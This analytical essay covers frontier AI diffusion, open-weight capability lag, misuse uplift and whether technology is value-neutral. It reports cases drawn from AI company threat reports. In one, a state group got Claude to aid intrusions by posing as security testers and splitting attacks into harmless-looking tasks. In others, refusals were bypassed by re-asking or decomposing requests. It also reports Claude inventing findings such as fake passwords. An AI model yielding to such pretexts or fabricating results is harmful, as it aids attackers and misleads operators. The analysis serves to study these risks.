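With a lag of four months, the leader can complete tasks about 1.8 times (2^(4/4.7)) as long as the follower can. With a lag of seven months, the ratio is about 2.8 (2^(7/4.7)). If the leader can complete a ten-hour task, the follower can complete one that takes roughly 3.6 to 5.5 hours.

The Decoder reports a similar result from a separate study by Lyptus Research, which used 291 tasks and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and a lag of about 5.7 months for open models. The lag is about one doubling time, so the factor is about 2.

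The calculation assumes that progress is steadily exponential and that open-weight models follow the same curve with a fixed delay. It also applies to task length a lag that AISI measured by success rates and steps completed. Finally, it assumes that testers give each model a large enough budget to show what it can do. This assumption is doubtful. In the Lyptus study, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when its budget rose from two million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) to ten million. This 3.4-fold increase is larger than the whole gap between open and closed models in the example. If open-weight models gain as much from a larger budget, a patient attacker with an older model could close much of that gap.

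Newer models have also improved faster than the trend. AISI reported that two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI saw no evidence in December that the acceleration would slow. If the doubling time fell to three months, a lag of 4 to 7 months would mean a capability gap of 2.5 to 5 times. Open-weight models could therefore fall further behind in capability even if they stayed the same number of months behind.

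The December test also shows that a modest lead in average capability can sometimes decide whether an attack succeeds. AISI had built a well-protected simulated network with no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Those flaws make the test a poor guide to attacks on real companies, but they don't obviously explain why one model always failed and the other two always succeeded.

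### Access is not effective use

Someone who has a model must still do something useful with it. In *Double or Nothing?*, Montgomery (2020) studies dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications, and distinguishes the spread of an invention from its adoption. He says states acquire inventions by buying them, begging for them (getting direct help from another government), stealing them, or copying them after seeing that they work. AI can spread in all these ways. Customers buy access, spies can steal weights, and every impressive release shows competitors what is possible.

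Montgomery's nuclear examples show how often states fail to make use of technology they acquire. One dataset he cites contains at least 14 cases between 1958 and 2002 in which a state received help with uranium enrichment or plutonium reprocessing. China, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea went on to build bombs. Libya, Iraq and Egypt never properly adopted what they received, and Libya did little more than unpack some of its centrifuge parts. In trying to replicate the American F-22 fighter, China had extensive cyber espionage, foreign help and sample aircraft to study, but Montgomery judges the resulting J-20 inferior in stealth, engines and electronics.

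Copying can even set a country back. Soviet physicists had a better bomb design of their own, but Montgomery argues that it was delayed by the decision to build an American-style weapon first.

He attributes many of these failures to missing tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down. The comparison with AI is weaker here because, unlike a buyer of centrifuge parts, someone who obtains a language model can ask the model itself how to install it and have an agent do some of the work. AI may therefore lower the barrier that stopped Libya, at least for tasks done entirely on a computer.

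In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that a group's *adoption capacity* depends on how much money a new method costs and how much the group must change its organisation to use it. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both, so few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing is cheap but requires a different kind of organisation, and many newer groups took it up while established ones such as the Provisional IRA did not. Commercial demand lowers the cost of AI, so organisational change may be the main obstacle to adopting it. That could favour small, new groups over armies, because they have fewer habits to give up.

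Jeffrey Ding applies a related idea to whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which studies general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computing. These technologies improve for decades, enter almost every industry and need many complementary inventions. Ding argues that the country that gains most is the one that spreads the technology through its economy, even if another country leads in the most glamorous industry. Spreading it takes many competent engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States trained more of the mechanical engineers who spread machine production, and it became the leading economy. Japan later excelled in consumer electronics without overtaking the United States, where computers spread more widely through the economy. If AI follows this pattern, the economies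 of two countries with the same models could diverge for decades.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base a conclusion about safety on the slow spread of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish advances in AI methods from the later stages, in which companies build products with those methods, users adopt the products, and organisations rearrange work around them. Methods can improve in months, while the later stages take years or decades. For example, factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had redesigned buildings and jobs around many small motors.

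Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish trying AI from relying on it. They cite an August 2024 survey which found that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Those figures are now old, though the distinction still holds. They conclude that society will have time to adapt, and that governments should make society more resilient instead of trying to stop AI from spreading.

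This is persuasive for hospitals, banks and factories, which must satisfy regulators, retrain staff and accept liability for their mistakes, but less so for an extortion gang. A gang can use a tool that fails nine times in ten, because its victims bear the damage and no regulator has to approve its methods. Some of the harms of AI could therefore spread faster than its benefits.

However, hostile groups do not exploit every technology they can get. In *Technology Innovation Is Great, But Strategy Is Better*, Blanken and Davis describe a study of shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, which analysts had wrongly expected to change warfare. Predicting what a gang or an insurgent group will do with AI requires evidence about such groups, which theories of economic growth can't provide.

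### Does wide access prevent a dangerous advantage?

A leader in AI can keep its lead permanently even if everyone else gets the same capabilities later. In the worked example, everyone gets each new capability within about seven months, but the leader stays ahead by a factor of about two every year. This is one problem with the argument that no one can gain a dangerous advantage from AI if everyone will have it. Paul Bracken, one of the strategists whose work Blanken and Davis summarise, makes a more moderate version of that argument, that cheaper technology levels the field among states.

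The inference also fails because equality among attackers doesn't make their victims safe. If every resident of a town received a master key to all the houses, no burglar would have an advantage over another, but the householders would be worse off than before. They would be safe only if they received better locks at the same time.

In computer security, a lead of a few months is long enough to matter. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. Developers had published these fixes but had not yet delivered them to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. If the delay before an update arrives is long enough to be dangerous, then half a year with a superior model certainly is too. Defenders of the shared-capability view could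 still argue that such a lead is too short to matter. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that advantages based on commercial technology will be short-lived, and that military capability will depend more on how fast states and armed groups adapt. This is plausible in conventional war, where armies take years to buy and absorb equipment.

A lead can protect people too. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. This is a reasonable answer to worries about short leads, but it also weakens the case for immediate sharing, because defenders benefit from the delay.

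The most contested point is whether sharing helps defenders as much as attackers. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that openness helps defence. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals. Both could be right about different defenders. A large software company can search its code for flaws with the newest model and release a fix within days, while a hospital may depend on old equipment that is hard to update.

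Nathan Lambert, a researcher who supports open models, wrote in early autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He believed that GLM-5.3 had reached the same capability threshold, and he saw little public evidence of harm in the month after its release. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, which people called Black October, followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits that he is nervous and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word.

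The wave does not settle the argument, because defenders can now repair the disclosed vulnerabilities and, as Lambert says of the Firefox attack, finding a flaw is only one step towards doing harm. But his earlier evidence was also weak, since attackers may need several months to learn to use a capability, and one quiet month therefore shows little. He quotes Anthropic's warning in April that the fallout from such capabilities "could be severe". Both that phrase and "more or less fine" are vague enough to fit almost any outcome.

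Wide sharing also gives the capability to hostile groups, and safeguards on open-weight models offer little protection. V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, so the testers asked again. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The usual reply is that hostile groups will get the capability anyway. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks this has already happened, and attributes the same belief to the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

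A single developer may be right that withholding its weights would make little difference. If Z.ai keeps its next model closed, Moonshot or DeepSeek may publish something almost as good. But this argument cannot excuse these companies as a group, since the capability spreads this quickly partly because they keep releasing their weights. If they all stopped, theft and independent research would still spread it, but probably more slowly. The claim that the capability will spread anyway therefore depends partly on developers acting on the view that release is acceptable.

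Some forms of sharing leave the safeguards in place. A company can give poor countries cheap access through its own interface and still ban a user who plans an attack. But the recipients would then depend on a foreign supplier that could raise the price or cut them off, and many of them hope to escape that dependence.

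## What hostile users gain from frontier AI

Hostile groups can already get capable models by downloading open weights or evading a company's ban. How much harm this adds depends on what they could have done without the models. A gang that already writes good ransomware gains little from a model that writes the same thing, but a gang that could never write any gains a lot. The tool swap measures this gain, which is called uplift.

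### Measuring uplift

The result of an uplift study depends on the task, the participants and the tool the comparison group has. A written test is cheap and safe, but it leaves out hands-on work. The participants' skill also matters, though it isn't obvious whether novices or experts would gain more. Novices have the most to learn but may not notice when a model is wrong, while experts need less help but can make better use of it.

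Companies that investigate real attacks also use the term "uplift", but more loosely. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, defines it as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have caused without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. Investigators see only what the attacker did with AI and have to estimate what the same person would have managed otherwise, so their uplift figures are informed judgements rather than measurements.

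Even a well-measured uplift on one task is not yet an estimate of harm. For one kind of attack over one year,

expected harm = number of hostile actors × chance that each makes an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage from a success

Suppose 1,000 people would like to carry out some attack, 1 percent of them try in a given year, and 5 percent of those who try succeed. That makes an average of 0.5 successes a year. If AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.4, the average rises to 0.7. If AI also makes the attack look feasible, so that twice as many people try, the average rises to 1.4. An experiment that measures only the chance of success would miss the larger of the two effects.

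The factors AI can change depend on who is using it:

- **Novices** lack skill, so AI could raise their chance of success and tempt more of them to try. It does much less to get them materials or a laboratory.
- **Criminal groups** attack all the time, so for them the second factor is better read as the number of attempts a year. AI can raise it by doing the work, and can raise the damage by sorting through stolen data.
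- **States** already employ experts. AI may add little to their chance of success against any one target, but it lets the same staff attack more targets at once.

AI doesn't obviously change how many people want to do harm, and defenders can use it to make all three groups less likely to succeed.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The best public measurement of what novices gain comes from biology. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants received safety training but no instruction in the methods.

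Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that would normally screen requests. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a laboratory virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet-only group (6.6 percent) completed all three.

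Nine successes are too few to show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would succeed. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. It estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could thus moderately reduce the chance of success or more than double it, though the estimated probability of some gain is 85.5 percent.

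The same statistical model estimates that AI multiplies success on the three core tasks together by 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Compounding the per-task estimate of 1.4 over three tasks would give about 2.7, but this assumes that AI helps equally at every step and that success at one step is independent of success at the next, and neither assumption is likely to hold.

AI helped most with growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. AI helped least with assembling DNA, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. The AI group requested materials earlier but was no better at requesting the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any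 single model, perhaps because videos show how to perform each step by hand.

These results may not hold for later models. Better models could stop giving wrong DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues point to newer biology tools that already make fewer of these errors. Poor manual technique is harder to correct with text. People may also get better at using models, since 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The upper limit of 2.6 therefore applies to novices with mid-2025 models and four hours of training in their use, and the researchers warn against treating their results as a worst case. The trial also supplied the laboratory and the materials, so it does not show how likely a lone attacker would be to succeed.

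It doesn't cover experts either. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer give this assurance for its current models. The people in its five biology cases were working scientists, some with state support. One used Claude for bird flu research over several weeks and thousands of messages. Claude helped plan studies, analyse data and edit the text, though the company's classifiers confined the work to its weakest models.

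Anthropic does not claim that these scientists meant harm. It acknowledges that it cannot be certain what the research was for, according to Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell*. If the scientists did not intend harm, the cases would not be misuse. The cases show that skilled people want this help badly enough to evade regional blocks, but not how much the AI helped them.

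### Espionage and data theft

Cyberattacks provide far more evidence of actual use, including a Chinese state-sponsored campaign in September 2025. The group behind it, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, persuaded Claude to take part by posing as security-firm employees testing defences, and split the attack into tasks that looked legitimate on their own. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the human spent five to twenty minutes.

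Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions among the roughly 30 targets. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source programs. In terms of the formula, the group gained many more attempts per person, but there is no sign that each attempt became more likely to succeed.

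By 2026 other groups were working in the same way. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic* reports that Anthropic has described a Russian espionage operation whose methods match those of Midnight Blizzard, a group the American government has linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI agents ran much of the phishing and data theft, while the human operator mostly refined the instructions. The agents also checked whether security products recognised the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected.

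A Chinese-speaking group in Hunan, which included two undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations. Its AI agents searched security products for unknown flaws even while the members were away, and one workflow found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The members built the workflows and stepped in once an intrusion was under way.

The same report also covers criminals and activists. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment for not publishing it, took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens covering over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. A single French-speaking activist used Claude to write code for attacking websites and took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, some of which listed people's political opinions.

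Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require skilled attackers. Anthropic's earlier *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) supports this with the case of a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written. But some of the newer examples are weaker evidence than they seem. One of the Hunan students already had experience in the field, having been an intern at a security company, and was interviewing for a job in offensive cyber operations.

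Anthropic analysed a larger sample of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3 percent used AI to make offensive tools such as malware, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary of the analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Anthropic found that the most dangerous users now differ from the rest in how well they organise AI agents, not in their technical skill. However, the sample includes only users Anthropic caught, and those who escaped notice may well be more technically skilled and better at organising agents.

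AISI's simulated network attacks show what a model can do when a tester asks, not what attackers have done with it. Mythos Preview stood out in these tests, yet Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos models. All the attacks Anthropic describes used weaker models.

This is probably partly because few people had access to Mythos and its safeguards were stricter. Many of these attackers also didn't need it, because they started from passwords and access keys that companies had left exposed. Some criminals do want the strongest models. One Russian-speaking group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, without success.

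### Fraud and propaganda

The propaganda cases show that a campaign's success may owe little to AI. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the operators hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. These employees interviewed experts and wrote reports in good faith. OpenAI placed the operation in the second-highest category of a scale for the impact of such campaigns because politicians in several countries had probably commented in response. It was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level.

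The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write their own internal reports, according to OpenAI's statement in Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*. Losing access would have left them with more paperwork, but the research centre could have carried on, so ChatGPT provided only a small uplift to a large harm.

AI was more central to an Iranian operation that OpenAI banned at the same time. People posing as seven Western journalists used ChatGPT to refine articles and write to editors, and about a dozen real outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 pieces. A fluent English writer could have done the same, but the operators would have had to find and pay one. Heavy use of AI does not guarantee an audience, though. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate fake institute, supposedly based in Israel, that its operators promoted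 with AI-written posts. The institute seems to have reached relatively few people.

Fraud follows a similar pattern. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported in August 2026 that criminals in the Cambodian town of Poipet used ChatGPT for romance scams, fake investments and false police calls. All of these scams are older than ChatGPT, but it lets a gang run more conversations at once, with fewer mistakes that might warn the victim.

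### Military plans and fielded weapons

Most of the military projects have not got much beyond the planning stage, though the plans are alarming. Anthropic describes six cases of weapons-related work, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen, and an Iranian case of naval reconnaissance. For five of the seven, the table shows separately what Claude did and how far the project got.

| Who | What Claude did | Furthest stage reported |
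|---|---|---|
| Weapons engineers in northern Yemen | Wrote guidance software and ran a flight simulation | A rocket test that appears to have failed |
| Freelancers in Russia | Wrote and tested code for a swarm of attack drones | Simulation, with some code on real circuit boards |
| A researcher linked to China's Academy of Military Sciences | Built software that ranks air-defence targets and plans jamming | A twelfth version, with a scenario of targets in Taiwan |
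| A person probably associated with a Chinese arms manufacturer | Drafted a specification and a proposal of over 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system | A proposal intended for the Chinese navy |
| An Iran-linked actor | Compiled public information on American naval forces | Handbooks with recommended targets |

None of these is evidence of a weapon in service. The Russian freelancers said they had received money from the defence ministry, but Anthropic could not verify this and does not regard them as a state body. A 200-page proposal may or may not persuade a navy to buy something. In the second Russian case, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries in China who could supply European goods despite trade controls. That could help Russia produce arms even if the weapons themselves involve no AI.

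The lack of fielded weapons is only mildly reassuring, since weapons take years to develop and the models have only recently become good at this work. Jacob Klein, who leads threat analysis at Anthropic, told Süddeutsche Zeitung that a year earlier the models would have been much less useful for improving a drone or a missile's software. The people in the table's cases also supplied the hardware and expertise, so the cases are better evidence that AI speeds up engineering than that it lets armies build weapons they otherwise could not.

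States have gained more from using AI for espionage. The Russian group described above stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. Such information is useful to an army at war even if no Russian weapon contains a language model.

Some of this work will continue without any American company's product. The researcher who built the jamming software also ran a model on an internal network and connected the software to it. Anthropic gives a similar example from Mali, where a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished platform runs entirely on local models, so banning the consultant's account did not shut it down.

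### New methods or faster old ones?

OpenAI and Google have described the change in different ways. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that hostile users were adding AI to their existing ways of working rather than building new ones around it, a view summed up in WPTV's headline, *‘Evolution, not revolution’*. A month later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced a new phase, in which attackers used malware that changes its behaviour while it runs. But the group's February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* stressed productivity gains in scouting targets, deceiving people and writing malware. By May, the group was describing a shift to using AI on an "industrial scale".

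Most of the evidence suggests that frontier AI helps hostile users carry out old methods faster. Phishing, extortion, fake journalists and stolen passwords were familiar long before 2022. But speed can change the result of an old method. Attackers have always rewritten malware once security products recognised it, and defenders could count on the rewriting to take time. If agents can rewrite it faster than a security company can distribute an update, the old defence may stop working. Anthropic argues that automation has shifted this burden back to defenders, "at least in theory".

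The clearest change is that AI itself has become a target for theft. Stealing accounts is an old crime, but the thief can also use an AI account to carry out the next crime. Criminals who broke into one company took the keys to its AI accounts and used those accounts to run further attacks. The victim paid for the computing, and the activity appeared under the victim's name. The Russian-speaking group that wanted the unreleased Claude model attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, using the same approach with small changes for each.

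Whether a method is new may matter little to a government. A police force that can investigate a hundred frauds a month cannot keep up with a thousand, even if they all use old methods.

### What the companies can see, and what they gain from telling it

Nearly all these cases come from companies reporting on their own products, and each company sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that hostile users combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages. One platform for virologists used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic could see that a refused request had gone elsewhere, but not how the other model responded. None of these companies can see what someone does with an open-weight model run at home.

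Anthropic also says that it chose the most notable and novel cases to publish and that they are not typical, so we cannot use them to estimate how common misuse is or whether it is growing faster than ordinary use. The operators' records are unreliable too. OpenAI found that the people behind the fake research centre had asked its models to find incidents they could claim credit for. An investigator who believed their internal reports would have overestimated the campaign.

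Some cases have evidence beyond the AI company's own logs. Google's reports draw on the work of Mandiant, its incident-response business, which investigates break-ins from the victims' side, and in July 2026 Microsoft published its own account of one method that the Russian espionage group used. Most of the other cases rest on one company's interpretation of its own logs.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how it reports these threats. It ends its account of GTG-1002 by arguing that the abilities the attackers exploited make Claude crucial for defence, and it advises security teams to experiment with AI. In its 2026 report, which covers competitors as well as spies, the company accuses seven Chinese laboratories, including Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of trying to copy Claude's capabilities. Such reports can support the case for restricting rivals by frightening readers, and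 can reassure customers and regulators by describing successful bans.

None of this means that the cases are false, but it affects which parts to trust most. Anthropic had little to gain from revealing that the operator of the virologists' platform was back within days of a ban. It also had little to gain from admitting that, although Claude refused nine in ten of an Iranian group's openly malicious requests, the safeguards became less reliable when the group broke the work into small pieces. Claims about what attackers could never have done without AI deserve more suspicion, because they make both the threat and the product look powerful and no outsider can check them.

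## Whether a technology can be dangerous apart from its use

In every case of misuse, a person chose to do harm, so one might conclude that the danger came entirely from that person. The general form of this idea is the *value-neutrality thesis*, which holds that a technology is neither good nor bad in itself and that only its uses can be good or bad. Someone can use a knife to commit murder or to peel an orange for a starving person. If the thesis is true, and if it applies to danger as well as to value, then the system-centred view is wrong about AI because it is wrong about every technology.

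### The case for neutrality

The philosopher Joseph Pitt defends the thesis in "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014), which takes its title from a slogan of the American gun lobby. The reasoning behind the slogan has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When an object plays a part in some harm, the harm follows from somebody's choice to use it.
2. Only people make choices.
3. So the object has no value or danger of its own.

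Pitt also has a more technical argument, which Miller reconstructs and attacks in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* Pitt argues that if objects contain values in any interesting sense, we should be able to find the values by examining the objects. He imagines someone searching the blueprint of a bridge for the designer's values and finding only measurements. He asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh. He accepts that engineers' values affect their decisions, but says that this is true of all human decisions, so we learn nothing special about technology from it.

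Even if Pitt is right about values, objects can still be dangerous. A cliff has no values, but it is dangerous to walk near in fog. The slogan's conclusion also doesn't follow from its premises, because a harm can depend on both a choice and an object. The man who drove into the crowd made a choice, but he also did more damage with a car than he could have with a knife.

### Winner's two kinds of political technology

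The classic argument against neutrality is Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), which is older than Pitt's paper. It describes two ways technologies can be political, by which Winner means that they affect who has power and authority over whom.

In some cases, a design settles a dispute within a community. Winner's example is a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. He writes that Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building, wanted to keep out twelve-foot buses and the poor and Black passengers who relied on them. The bridges would keep the buses out even if the drivers who passed under them had no such motive. Miller notes that other scholars dispute this history, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on it.

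Winner's tomato harvester is a better example because nobody planned the harm. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that cut the cost of harvesting by about $5 to $7 a ton. But it cost more than $50,000, and only large farms could use it profitably. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and Winner reports that mechanisation had eliminated some 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s. The farmers who bought the machine used it to pick tomatoes, as its designers intended. One can blame the farmers' choices for the lost jobs, but kinder farmers with the same machine and competitors would probably have made similar choices.

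In Winner's other kind of case, a technology requires a particular political arrangement, or at least strongly favours one. He thinks the atom bomb requires a rigid chain of command, even in a democracy, because it is too lethal to leave to anyone's discretion. Advocates of solar power make the weaker claim that it suits a decentralised society without requiring one. The difference matters because it is much easier to show that a technology and a form of power often occur together than to show that the technology could not work under any other.

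Winner allows that a technology can be flexible in some respects and rigid in others, as frontier AI is. Only large organisations can train a frontier model, but a released open-weight model can run almost anywhere. AI therefore doesn't require centralised control as the bomb does, though fear of theft could still push governments towards it. Winner discusses a proposal to fuel reactors with plutonium, which critics feared would justify wiretapping and background checks because terrorists might steal the fuel. A government could make the same case for watching everyone with access to the weights of a dangerous model.

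### How far Miller's reply succeeds

Miller proposes a test in response to Pitt's challenge to find the values in an artefact. An artefact embodies a value if it performs a function that serves that value, if it needs certain physical features to perform the function well, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. He thinks bars across a city bench can reveal hostility to homeless people, because they stop people from lying down.

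The last condition is hard to apply even to a bench, since a city could say that the bars help elderly people stand up. It is harder still to apply to general-purpose AI, because a model's skill at finding holes in a company's software also helps the company repair them, so there is nearly always another reasonable justification. A model retrained only to write ransomware would probably pass the test. Miller offers the test as a sufficient condition, so failing it doesn't prove that a model is neutral.

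Miller is more persuasive about why built-in values are not trivial. A decision built into concrete can outlast the opinions behind it, and rebuilding is expensive. His example is the New York subway. Its builders could have made it accessible to disabled people at the start, but doing so now would require extensive digging. Released weights last in a similar way, because a developer who regrets a decision made in training can't recall the copies.

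Miller goes too far when he argues that some technologies are so evil that nobody should build them even in an emergency. His example is a gas chamber for zombies. Elsewhere he says that the values in an artefact depend on its setting, so that a gun is neutral if it is floating in empty space or held by aliens it can't hurt. If the setting matters that much, a strange enough emergency might justify building the gas chamber. "Dangerous in itself" has to mean dangerous in the settings where people are likely to have the technology, since nothing is dangerous in every imaginable setting.

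Pitt also worries that people will blame machines to escape responsibility for their own actions. The worry is reasonable, and it also applies to AI. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that talk of autonomous models lets OpenAI avoid responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in. But people can also excuse themselves by claiming that technology is neutral. Miller recalls that Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, claimed at Nuremberg that he had dealt only with technical matters.

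We can blame a person for harm and also recognise that the object involved was dangerous. The philosophy blog Dance of Reason (2014) argues that guns and social networks can lead people to do wrong when they otherwise would not have, and that saying so excuses nobody. For example, we hold a carmaker responsible for faulty brakes because the brakes were dangerous.

### Four senses of "dangerous in itself"

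Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "dangerous in itself", which people use in at least four senses:

- The technology harms people in ordinary use, as asbestos does.
- It makes some harmful acts much easier than before, as a firearm does.
- Its mere existence changes how others behave, as a nuclear arsenal does.
- It selects its own means to an end, as an AI agent does.

Asbestos insulated buildings well and resisted fire, but its fibres caused fatal diseases in people who had used it just as the manufacturer advised. Builders chose to install it, but they did so for insulation, and builders with better intentions would have done the same damage. If every earlier decision counts as the choice from which a harm follows, then earthquake deaths also follow from choices, since people chose to live near a fault. The first premise of the slogan is then nearly always true, but it no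 longer supports the conclusion that the danger lies in use. Pitt could still insist that asbestos has no values, but that would not show that it was safe until someone misused it.

The neutrality thesis is most plausible for firearms. A gun makes killing easier, but a murder still requires someone who wants to kill. A defender of the thesis can admit that some tools are more effective than others, but can't easily accept that a gun might change what its owner wants to do. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek thinks it does, because holding a gun makes someone a potential gunman. Santa Clara University's *Time to Re-think a Bad Slogan* similarly argues that a gun can habituate people to killing, though it doesn't compel anyone to kill.

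Personal experience doesn't settle whether carrying a gun makes someone more inclined to violence. Miller carried an M-16 for about three years in a non-combat military post and says it felt like a heavy broomstick. He contrasts his experience with that of Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero, and believed he would eventually have pulled the trigger. Finding out who is more typical would require comparing similar people with and without guns. The same question arises for AI whenever a model makes an attack look feasible to someone who would otherwise never have tried.

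A nuclear arsenal can change the behaviour of other states without anyone firing a missile. People who think technology is neutral can fairly answer that threatening people with a weapon is a way of using it. That explains deliberate deterrence, but it explains less well why a neighbour might arm in response to missiles whose owner has threatened nobody. The neighbour does choose to arm, but a kinder owner may not change that choice, because the neighbour can't be sure of the owner's intentions or the next government's.

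Ordinary weapons can also have effects apart from their use. In *On Guns and other Devices*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg writes that a society where guns circulate freely differs from one that controls them strictly. Residents who never touch a gun may still change where they walk at night. Similarly, the release of DeepSeek's R1 model shocked policymakers in Washington, although nobody had used it to attack anyone.

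With agents, the problem is the premise that only people make choices. Suppose a passenger asks a taxi driver to reach the airport quickly, and the driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist. The passenger chose the destination and the hurry, but not the red light. Similarly, when someone gives an agent a goal, the agent's software selects many of the steps, possibly including one that no person selected or would have approved. We can avoid the word "choosing" if it implies a mind, but the step is just as dangerous.

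A defender of neutrality can trace the step back to the developers, who chose how to train the agent and what permissions to give it. They may well deserve the blame, as Khlaaf argues. But as in the asbestos case, the defender has moved from the choice to do a harmful thing to any choice that came before the harm. This defends the slogan by making it trivial, which is what Pitt accuses his opponents of doing when they say that technology contains values.

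### Arms with preferences

People in security studies, where the use-centred view is most common, also worried that weapons might select their own means. Roff's *Strategic Surprise?* (2016), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, is about an American plan to keep a military lead through new technology. Roff expected groups of unmanned vehicles to work together with little supervision. She also expected computers to turn the data into a few courses of action for a commander, and the speed of operations to force armed forces to delegate still more. She warned that theories of bargaining and escalation might need rethinking, and ended, "We all love Schelling, but now the arms have their own preferences and influence."

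Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence* explains how states use the power to hurt in bargaining. In this kind of theory, governments have the preferences, and weapons only give them ways to act. If a weapon system ranks the options before a commander sees them, the ranking can affect what the state does, even though nobody in the government chose the ranking.

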